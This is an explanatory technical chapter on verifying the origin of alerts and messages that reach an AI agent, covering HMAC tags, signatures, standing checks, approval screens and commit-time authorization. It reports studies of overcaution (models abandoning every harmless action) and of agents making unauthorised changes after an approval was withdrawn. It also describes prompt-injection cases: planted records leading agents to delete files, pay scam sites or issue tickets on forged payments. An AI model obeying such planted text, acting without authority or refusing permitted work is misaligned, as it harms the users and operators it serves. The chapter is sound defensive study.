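Data-flow tracking depends on data being labeled correctly when it first enters the agent. The harness has to identify the sender of a webhook event before it can attach that label.

### Message authentication codes and digital signatures

Suppose the online shop's monitoring service and the agent's harness share a secret key, a long random value that nobody else knows. Before sending an alert, the service computes a short tag from the key and the message. It sends the message and the tag, but not the key. The harness repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the two tags match, someone with the key made the tag for exactly this message.

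HMAC mixes the secret key into the hash of the message, so nobody can compute the right tag without the key. With a plain hash, an attacker could change the message and compute a new hash. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* gives an example that programmers can use to test their code. The key "It's a Secret to Everybody" and the message "Hello, World!" produce a 64-character tag that starts with 757107ea. Changing one letter of the message would produce a completely different tag.

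A digital signature does the same job as a message authentication code, but with two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't make new signatures. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures* that anyone who can check a message authentication code can also make one. An attacker who broke into the harness could therefore impersonate the monitoring service. With digital signatures, the attacker would find only the public key. Technical documents often call message authentication codes signatures too.

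### A signed alert

A tag over the alert's text alone would leave some gaps, so the monitoring service in this example also includes the time and a unique event number:

tag = HMACₖ(timestamp ‖ event ID ‖ body)

Here k is the shared key, and ‖ again means joining the values. The service has to include the length of each value, because otherwise different alerts could produce the same joined text. For example, event 12 with the body "34 errors" and event 123 with the body "4 errors" both become "1234 errors".

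When a request reaches the webhook, the harness does the following:

1. It looks up the key that belongs to the monitoring service.
2. It recomputes the tag from the timestamp, ID and body it received, and discards the request if the tags differ or the tag is missing.
3. It discards the request if the timestamp is more than, say, five minutes old.
4. It discards the request if it has already accepted an event with that ID. Otherwise it records the ID.
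5. It places the alert in the context, labelled as a report from the monitoring service.

An ordinary comparison in the second step stops at the first character that differs, so its running time can reveal how much of a guessed tag was right. GitHub therefore tells programmers to use a function that always takes the same time.

A language model is the wrong place to authenticate the sender of an event. It would have to carry out a long calculation without error, and it would need the key in its context, where planted text might trick it into revealing the key. The model could use a tool for the calculation, but it would still decide whether to call the tool and whether to accept the result, and it would make both decisions after reading the forged alert.

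Experiments with planted memory records show that a model's own judgement can be unreliable. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) gave models a tool for deleting files and a record asking them to use it. GPT-5.5 never deleted the files when the record was full of capital letters and claims of system authority. It deleted them in 84% of trials when the record calmly described routine maintenance, and in every trial when the record suggested that everyone had agreed. An HMAC check would have rejected all of these records, whatever their wording.

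Even correct checking code gives no protection if the program ignores its result. Backman and colleagues note that developers sometimes switch off enforcement while debugging, and that tests with valid messages won't reveal that it is off, since those messages get through either way. They recommend also testing with invalid signatures.

### Five attacks on the alert

The check stops three of the following attacks.

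| Attack | Does the harness accept the alert? | Field or rule responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the body on the way | No | The tag covers the body |
| A stranger writes an alert in the service's name | No | The tag requires the service's key |
| Someone sends a genuine alert again | No | Timestamp and list of used IDs |
| A thief signs an alert with the service's key | Yes | None, until the company replaces the key |
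| The service relays text that an attacker wrote | Yes | None |

A forged sender is slightly harder to stop when several services have keys, because a chat service could sign a message with its own valid key but name the monitoring service as the sender. The harness therefore has to check both that the tag is correct and that the key belongs to the claimed sender.

In a replay attack, the attacker captures a real alert and sends it again later. For example, replaying last month's alert about a faulty payment library might lead the agent to remove a version that now works. The old tag is still correct for the old message, so the replay passes the second step of the check. The harness can reject it because its timestamp is too old, and the attacker can't update the timestamp without the key. During the first five minutes, when the timestamp is still acceptable, the harness can detect a replay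 by its repeated event ID. Since the timestamp check rejects older messages, the harness only has to remember recent IDs.

Someone who has stolen the key can sign a new alert with the current time and an unused ID. Backman and colleagues recommend changing keys regularly, which limits how long a stolen one works, and storing them in separate systems that are harder to break into.

The last attack requires no key. When an alert quotes a log line that a visitor planted, the service computes the tag over the whole alert, including the visitor's words. Every check passes, because the service did send this alert and nobody changed it.

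The service could mark, inside the signed body, which fields it measured and which it copied from logs. The harness could then trust the marks and treat the copied fields as untrusted input, though the marks wouldn't show whether the alert's explanation was true.

### What current standards and products check

If the user sets a secret for a GitHub webhook, GitHub computes an HMAC tag for each message from the secret and the message body and sends it in a header. If the user doesn't set a secret, GitHub sends no tag, so the receiver's code has to reject messages without one. GitHub's instructions don't describe a timestamp or event ID in the tag, or a check for replays. A receiver could detect replays by keeping a list of the tags it has accepted, since a replayed body would have the same tag, but without a signed timestamp it could never safely delete old entries.

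A valid tag shows only that GitHub sent the event, so a stranger's comment can arrive with a valid tag and still falsely claim to be from a maintainer.

HTTP Message Signatures is a proposed internet standard for signing web requests and responses. Most web traffic already uses TLS, which encrypts a connection and protects it from tampering. But TLS covers only one connection, and a request may pass through several. For example, a company's gateway often decrypts a request and opens a new connection to the program that handles it. A signature on the message itself can remain valid across all of these connections.

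The standard has fields for a signature's creation time, expiry time and key identifier, and for a nonce to detect replays. Each application chooses which of these fields to require and which parts of the message the sender must sign. Backman and colleagues warn that an attacker can change any unsigned part without affecting the signature. The standard doesn't sign the message body directly, so the sender puts a hash of the body in a header and signs the header. The receiver must check both the signature and the hash, or an attacker could replace the body and leave the signed header alone.

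Agents also communicate through dedicated protocols. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin et al., 2025) describes the two best known. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from April 2025, lets agents work with one another. Any such protocol has to separate permission to connect from proof of who wrote a message. An access token that an agent presents to a tool server concerns the agent's right to use the server and is no evidence about the text in the server's reply. Similarly, when an agent publishes a signed card describing itself, the signature does not cover the messages the agent sends later.

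| Mechanism | What it authenticates | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| TLS | The connection, normally including the server's identity | What happens to the message before or after that connection |
| GitHub webhook tag | Each message, as coming from GitHub | Replays, and who wrote the text GitHub passes on |
| HTTP Message Signatures | The signed parts of each message, as coming from a key holder | Unsigned parts, and replays if the application doesn't check for them |
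| Access token for a tool server | The caller's right to use the server | The server's reply |
| Signed agent card | The publisher of the card | The agent's later messages |

### Signing what passes between model and tools

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared four vendors and found that Anthropic and Google sign part of what their models produce. The harness sends earlier output back with each request, and someone could alter that output before it returns. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its servers can verify it when it comes back. Google's signatures also cover tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing.

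This protects the model's own output from later changes. It wouldn't stop the false code review that Choi and colleagues describe, because the forged tool call is text inside a genuine tool result and needs no signature of its own.

A relay between the agent and the model can also tamper with a tool call. Many coding agents let users send their traffic through such a relay, often to save money or get around regional restrictions. The relay has to decrypt each message to forward it, so TLS doesn't protect against the relay itself. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a malicious relay that changed one field of the model's reply. In 69.0% of the real Django bug fixes they tested, the altered code passed the public tests but failed a hidden security check. They cite an earlier survey of 428 relays sold on public markets, nine of which injected code into replies.

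Their defence, sign-c, works as follows:

1. The provider signs the parts of the reply that the agent will act on, such as a tool's name and arguments.
2. The relay reads and forwards the reply. It can reformat the signed parts without breaking the signature, because both ends first convert them to a standard form.
3. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. It remembers which routes should have signatures, so the relay can't avoid the check by removing one.

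Luo and colleagues report that sign-c rejected every tampered reply and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. Any correct signature check should catch changes to the signed fields, so the lack of false rejections is more informative. The defence requires the provider's cooperation. It also covers the model's reply but not the tool results the model reads, so if a planted log entry leads the model to request a harmful command, the provider will sign that command.

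AttestMCP, a proposal in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), protects the next stage, where the agent's request goes to a tool. Each request gets the tag

σ = HMAC(K, s ‖ t ‖ hash(args)),

where K is a key for the current session, s identifies the session, t identifies the tool, and args are the arguments. A table fixed in advance lists the tools and arguments the agent may use, and the model can't add to it. An attacker can't move a tag to another session or tool, but the formula has no timestamp or nonce. Two identical requests in the same session therefore have the same tag, and the tool would need another way to detect a replay.

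Leong tested a method closer to signing pieces of the prompt. Software outside the model attached an HMAC tag to every legitimate memory record and checked the tag before the record could enter the context. The check rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. Leong calls this a test of whether the code works, not a measure of resistance to a determined attacker, since a correct check always rejects a wrong tag. The paper comes without code or data, so others can't easily repeat the test.

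Signing only memory records also lets an attacker bypass the check by putting the same false message in a tool result, which reaches the model without needing a tag. To close this gap, the harness would have to check every source that outsiders can influence.

The same study tested a case that signed alerts don't protect against, in which a legitimate program signs an attacker's text. With such a record in the context, four models attempted the requested deletion in 62% to 100% of trials. A second barrier, outside the model, allowed a deletion only with a separate permission for a particular folder. The program that signed the record normally couldn't issue that permission. In later tests, no file outside the permitted folder was deleted, despite 83 attempts. When the agent had permission for the folder, however, it deleted files there in 31 of 42 trials. The permission limited the damage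 to one folder but didn't establish that anyone wanted the files deleted.

Similarly, a valid signature on a tool's code does not guarantee that the code is safe. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tested tools with hidden code that leaked data. One tool with a valid signature still leaked two planted marker values when the system checked signatures and also tracked data flow.

### What the model does with a verified origin

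After checking a message's signature, a harness usually has to indicate to the model where the message came from. The simplest way is to add a label to the context, such as "verified message from the monitoring service" above the alert. But even if the signature check is reliable, the label is ordinary text, which an attacker can imitate and the model can misinterpret.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, measured this with coding agents that had to choose between two software packages. The attacker published one package under a genuine account and falsely claimed in its description that the other was no longer under development. The description contained no instruction, and the attacker didn't forge a sender or break into anything.

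The attack succeeded in all 72 trials without a defence, and in 69 of 72 when the package had a valid signature, a difference small enough to be chance. In 36 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the publisher's claim about a competitor, although the signature only showed who had published the package.

The researchers then tried to make the origin clearer to the model, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model.

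| Change to the description | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Present it as a statement by its publisher | 72 of 72 |
| Also warn that nobody checks claims about other packages | 51 of 72 |
| Mark the false sentence and say it must not decide the choice | 3 of 72 |
| Remove the false sentence | 0 of 72 |

Naming the publisher had no effect on the attack. The model repeated that the description came from the attacker's package and then reasoned as if the claim were true. Marking the exact sentence worked much better, but software had to find the sentence first. In the three remaining failures, the model mistook the mark for an official warning about the honest package and so gave the claim more weight.

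Models differ greatly in how easily this attack misleads them. When an agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 chose the attacker's package in none of 72 trials and Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43. The results for Flash-Lite show that a harness shouldn't rely on a written label for a decision that matters, though a label may still be useful for other models.

The harness can give the model a written label to help it understand the alert. It can also keep the verified origin in its own records and check them before allowing an action, as CaMeL does with its labels. For events from outside, a signature check would give the harness a reliable origin to record.

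### Which sources may assert what

A reliable record of a message's source doesn't establish whether that source should influence a particular decision. OpenClaw's wake hook, for example, authenticated its callers but gave their text too much authority. Louck and colleagues had the same problem when they applied CaMeL, using rules based on origin, to their package choices. One set of rules blocked every legitimate choice because all package names came from outside the user's request. Two looser sets stopped no attacks because the attacker's description came from the expected source.

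They propose a check on what they call standing, the right of a particular source to make a particular claim. For a claim by source s about subject u, they define

ADMISSIBLE(s, u, p, v) = true if s = u or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p), and false otherwise.

Here p is the kind of claim, such as "is no longer under development", and v is the value it gives. AUTHORITY(p) is the list of sources that may make this kind of claim about others. A publisher can describe its own package, but it must be on the list to claim that a rival's package is no longer under development. The value v doesn't affect the result, so the check doesn't require establishing whether the claim is true.

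Deciding who may make a claim is a simple lookup, but software first has to extract the claim from ordinary prose. A language model used for this step flagged 0.9% of 645 honest pairs of descriptions. Removing the flagged sentence stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. A second model flagged honest descriptions at about the same rate, but only two of the eight flagged by either model were flagged by both, so individual decisions are less reliable than the totals. Across a wider set of 13 models, removing the sentence did not stop 10.3% of otherwise successful attacks.

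For the online shop, the list might let the monitoring service report error rates and response times, and the installation system report which library version is running. The engineer on call could approve going back to an old version. A log line copied from a visitor would not be accepted as evidence of what caused a fault, even inside a signed alert. This only works if the harness records that the visitor wrote the line. If it attributes the whole alert to the monitoring service, it will apply that service's entry on the list to the visitor's text.

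Someone has to maintain the list of authorised senders. Louck and colleagues suggest that a software registry decide whether a package counts as withdrawn, the owner of the original project name its successor, and recognised security teams issue warnings about flaws. If the list omits those teams, the check will remove their genuine warnings along with attackers' false ones. Louck and colleagues leave open who would settle disputes and how registries would recognise one another's lists.

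In a company, the list's natural owner is whoever is responsible for the systems the agent can change. The list should be stored where the agent can't edit it, or an attacker could first persuade the agent to add a new source. The rule also lets every source make claims about itself, including false ones. For example, a monitoring service with a faulty sensor is allowed to report that the checkout is down when it isn't, and the report will carry a valid signature.

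## Checking a claim before acting on it

An agent has to examine the system a signed alert describes to find out whether the alert is true. It should therefore treat an alert as a reason to investigate, and base its actions on what it finds. This still lets the agent make repairs, unlike the instruction in *LogJack* not to execute any fixes.

Agents don't reliably check claims unprompted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes tests in which agents recovered worst when tools returned plausible but corrupted data with no error code, because they trusted the output. The harness should require a check before actions that matter.

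### An alert that a server must be wiped

Suppose the online shop's agent receives an alert at night that an intruder has taken over the order server and that someone must wipe it immediately. If the alert is true, every minute helps the intruder. If it is forged, an agent that obeys will destroy the shop's orders on the attacker's behalf. A careful agent could proceed as follows:

1. It lists what it should find if the alert is true, such as unfamiliar programs, new user accounts or traffic to an unknown address. It doesn't use any link or command in the alert, because a forger would have chosen those too.
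2. It looks for these signs through a separate channel. An intruder who controls the server can falsify its answers, so the agent gets the network traffic record from the cloud provider and examines a copy of the disk on another machine.
3. It compares the results with the alert. They may support it, contradict it or settle nothing.
4. Unless they clearly contradict the alert, it takes a step it can reverse. It disconnects the server, keeps the copy of the disk and sends customers to a spare server.
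5. If a wipe still seems necessary, it asks the engineer on call to approve wiping that particular disk.
6. Just before the wipe, it checks again. An engineer may have repaired the server in the meantime, or the backup may have failed.

Disconnecting the server limits what an intruder can do and gives the agent time to investigate. The shop may lose sales, but the agent can reconnect the server if the alert turns out to be false. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with software practitioners, found that people also consider whether an action can be undone when they decide what to permit.

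### What makes a second source independent

A second source is independent if someone who falsified the first would need different access to falsify the second. The chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong | first wrong),

where the last term is the chance that the second source is wrong when the first one is. Suppose each source is wrong 1% of the time. If they fail separately, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. If both read the same log, the last term is close to 1, and the second source adds almost nothing. Sentry's agent Seer, for example, repeated an attacker's log entry as its own finding, so it would have seemed to confirm the entry.

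The second source also has to be relevant to the part of the claim that is in doubt. In Pasquini and colleagues' attack, that part was the explanation for the errors, not their number.

An attacker can also supply both sources. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a scam built around a fake Python library with a documentation website and a GitHub page. An agent that compared the two would have found that they agreed. The attacker had ten such GitHub projects linked to scam sites, and had filled the library's website with keywords to rank highly in searches. Another scam site's metadata falsely named the domain of the company it imitated as its publisher. A check therefore has to start from something the attacker didn't supply, such as a web address the user saved earlier.

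### Zscaler's test on scam sites

Zscaler, a security company, found these sites in use and tested how agents running on 26 models responded to them. Text hidden from human visitors on the fake library's website told agents they needed a $3 developer licence to fix an error. Agents could pay by card or send cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet, and the site would then generate a fake key.

The test agent could browse the web and make payments. Its instructions were to help developers and decide for itself which tools to use. It had no spending limit, but it ran in a sandbox with no real money. The four models that paid were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

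The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the models which addresses were trustworthy.

| What the model received | Models that trusted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| The fake site and other web pages, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site and the official site | None |

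These results are weak evidence that a genuine reference helps. Only one model failed in each of the first two conditions, so the drop to zero could be chance. A different model failed each time, so adding other web pages corrected one model and misled another. Zscaler also supplied the official site, whereas an agent working alone would first have to find out which site was official, which is what the scam misrepresents.

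Zscaler sells protection against such attacks and advertises it at the end of its post. It doesn't report how many times it ran each model. It says the results show "measurable real-world impact", but the payments in the test were simulated. The attacker's wallet had received some real payments, but these were larger than the amounts the site requested, so they aren't evidence that an agent had fallen for the scam.

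### Making the back end confirm the facts

For some claims, the service that carries out an action can check the facts itself. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) gives the example of Varda, a fictional travel agent devised at the security company Akamai. Varda may issue a ticket only if the conversation contains a successful payment. An attacker who has learned this rule and the format of Varda's tool results can insert a false payment result into the conversation. Varda then requests a booking with an invented transaction number.

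To prevent this, the booking service should look up the transaction in the payment database, regardless of the model's output. Amit recommends that every back-end tool check its inputs this way. The service should also confirm that the payment succeeded, covers the price, belongs to this customer and hasn't already been used for another ticket. Otherwise an attacker could reuse the transaction number from a cheap flight to book a more expensive one.

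A tool that wipes servers could check the backup system and run only if a recent copy exists. This wouldn't establish whether there had been a break-in, but it would reduce the damage from a mistaken wipe. Back-end validation works best for facts that a database records, which don't include whether an intruder is present.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires. The shop's agent could have permission to restart and disconnect servers at night, but not to wipe disks or delete backups. A forged alert could then trick the agent into taking a server offline for a while, but not into destroying data.

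The permission should also cover the details of each call, such as which server the agent may disconnect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in each call by default.

Attackers can adapt to spending limits. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that the scammers may have asked for only $1 to $5 in order to stay within agents' usual limits. A list of approved payees would stop such a payment, while a spending cap would only limit the total loss.

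*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) discusses purchasing agents that share an allowance. If two agents check the remaining allowance at the same moment, both may find enough left for one more purchase and together exceed the allowance. The system therefore has to check the allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step.

### Commit-time authorization

Suppose the engineer approves the wipe and then withdraws the approval after finding that the alert was false. The agent may already have prepared the command. Like a phone agent whose screen changes during the reasoning gap, it would be acting on an out-of-date observation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization to prevent this. At the moment a change takes effect, the service that makes it must confirm that:

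- a valid approval covers this exact change
- the facts on which the approval depended are still true
- any earlier steps it required are complete
- the agent is still allowed to act by this route

The details being checked must all belong to the same approval. In one example, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and is still valid, while approval 4 covered version 8 but its owner has withdrawn it. If the ticket is now at version 8, a careless check could combine approval 3's valid status with the current version number, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

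The check and the change also have to happen in one indivisible step, or someone could withdraw the approval between them. Santos-Grueiro tested this with separate approval and ticket services. The table shows whether the change went through without valid approval. Each result was the same in all 15 runs.

| Protection | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
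| None | Yes | Yes |
| Check only that the ticket is unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Check the approval and ticket, then act | No | Yes |
| Use up a single-use reservation while making the change | No | No |

A reservation is a short-lived permission for one exact change, which the approval service issues and the ticket service uses up. If someone withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation can remain valid until it expires. The design in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) deals with this by cancelling outstanding reservations whenever the policy or the relevant facts change. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the extra checks added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

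Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in an earlier paper also titled *Mind the Gap*, combined pairs of tools so that the check and the action ran with no model reasoning between them. This reduced the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, which would give an attacker much less time but would not eliminate the gap.

Models don't always check a claim when they can. Santos-Grueiro told five models not to make a change unless its approval and conditions still held, then altered the approval or a condition during the task. Without notice of the alteration, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. With a notice, GPT did so in one run and Sonnet in none. When the models had a tool for checking the status instead of a notice, GPT used it after the alteration in 34 runs and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet used it in 12 and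 made 22.

Real products have had related flaws. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code in which an approval didn't cover what the agent did. In 12 of these, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the approval was flawed from the start. For example, an approval screen left out some of a command's arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change, such as a rewrite of the approved script. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

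Commit-time authorization doesn't test whether the alert was true. If the engineer approved the wipe because of a forged alert, the approval is still valid. But the company could make the approval depend on independent evidence of a break-in, which the service would check again before the wipe.

### What an approval screen should show

The approval prompts in Choi and colleagues' attacks failed because they left out the important fact or repeated the deceived agent's account. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested approval screens that take their information from a trusted record of the agent's tool calls. In the main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient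 is correct and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless.

The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
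| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence linked to the relevant log entries | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the source data. The benefit of organising that data around the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the screen organised this way lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

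Before the wipe, the engineer should see the original alert, the provider's traffic record, exactly which disk would be wiped and when it was last backed up. The screen should also mark any text that an outsider could have written, because source data can contain planted claims too.

Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of unsafe requests, and real users may do worse. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas an engineer who rarely sees an unsafe request may get used to clicking "approve". *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to cookie banners and suggests requiring people to authenticate themselves for the most sensitive decisions. Frequent requests for minor actions would make the habit worse.

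### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help decide which actions need a check. Let p be the share of alerts that are forged, H the harm of acting on a forged one, C the cost of checking and D the cost of delaying the response to a true one. Acting immediately costs pH on average. If the check always gives the right answer, checking first costs C + (1 − p)D, so it is worthwhile when

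pH > C + (1 − p)D.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of wipe alerts are forged, a needless wipe costs $200,000, a check costs $5, and delaying a genuine wipe costs $500. Acting immediately costs an average of $2,000 per alert, and checking first costs an average of $500. With these costs, checking is worthwhile if more than about one alert in 400 is forged.

If disconnecting the server first costs $100 but reduces the cost of delay to $20, the average cost falls to about $125. For a restart, a mistake might cost $50 and a delay $20, so checking would be worthwhile only if more than a third of the alerts were forged.

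Real checks make mistakes. Let r be the share of forged alerts that the check catches, f the share of true alarms that it wrongly dismisses, and L the loss from ignoring a true alarm. Checking is then worthwhile when

prH > C + (1 − p)(D + fL).

Suppose the check catches 90% of forgeries but dismisses 2% of true alarms, and each ignored break-in costs $300,000. Checking before the wipe, without disconnecting the server, now costs about $6,640 per alert, more than three times as much as acting immediately. The check is worthwhile only if it dismisses fewer than about one true alarm in 230. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 14% of legitimate requests even with the best screen. If the check rejects an alert, the server should therefore stay disconnected and the alert should stay open for further investigation.

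Shi and colleagues propose a related rule based on the ratio of trust in the agent's beliefs and intentions to the risk of the action. The agent may act if the ratio is high, a person decides if it is intermediate, and the action is blocked if it is low. Using the rule requires someone to quantify trust, which is at least as hard as estimating the share of forged alerts.

The share of notifications that are forged can change, because attackers respond to the agent's checking policy. If an agent checks before wiping data but not before restarting servers, an attacker can send a hundred forged restart alerts. The calculation of whether to check should therefore include the total harm that repeated small actions could do, and use separate estimates for authenticated and unauthenticated sources.

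### Ignoring a true alarm

An attacker can also exploit an agent's caution. They might send many false alarms until the company raises its threshold for responding, then break in. They might plant text that makes a real attack look harmless, as in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. Or they might disable the second source, so the agent keeps waiting for confirmation that never arrives.

If the agent blocked every action it couldn't confirm, this last attacker could stop legitimate work too. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the telemetry and blocked every uncertain action, one agent completed 76.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 83.3% with full telemetry.

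Some models are also too cautious. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, models had to carry out or abandon a prepared action, sometimes after a warning that its authorisation was no longer valid. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only four of 215 cases with a warning, but it also abandoned all 54 harmless actions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never went ahead after a warning and abandoned 32 of the harmless actions. The models could not recheck the facts, which GPT-5.6 Sol gave as its reason for stopping, so they might do better in practice.

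The shop's agent needs a time limit for its check. For example, if the traffic record is still unavailable after two minutes, the agent could disconnect the server and call an engineer. It should treat the missing record as a separate fault, and many false alarms from one source should not lower the priority of alarms from another. An attacker could still use a forged alert to take the server offline temporarily, so the agent also needs a limit on how many servers it may disconnect at once.
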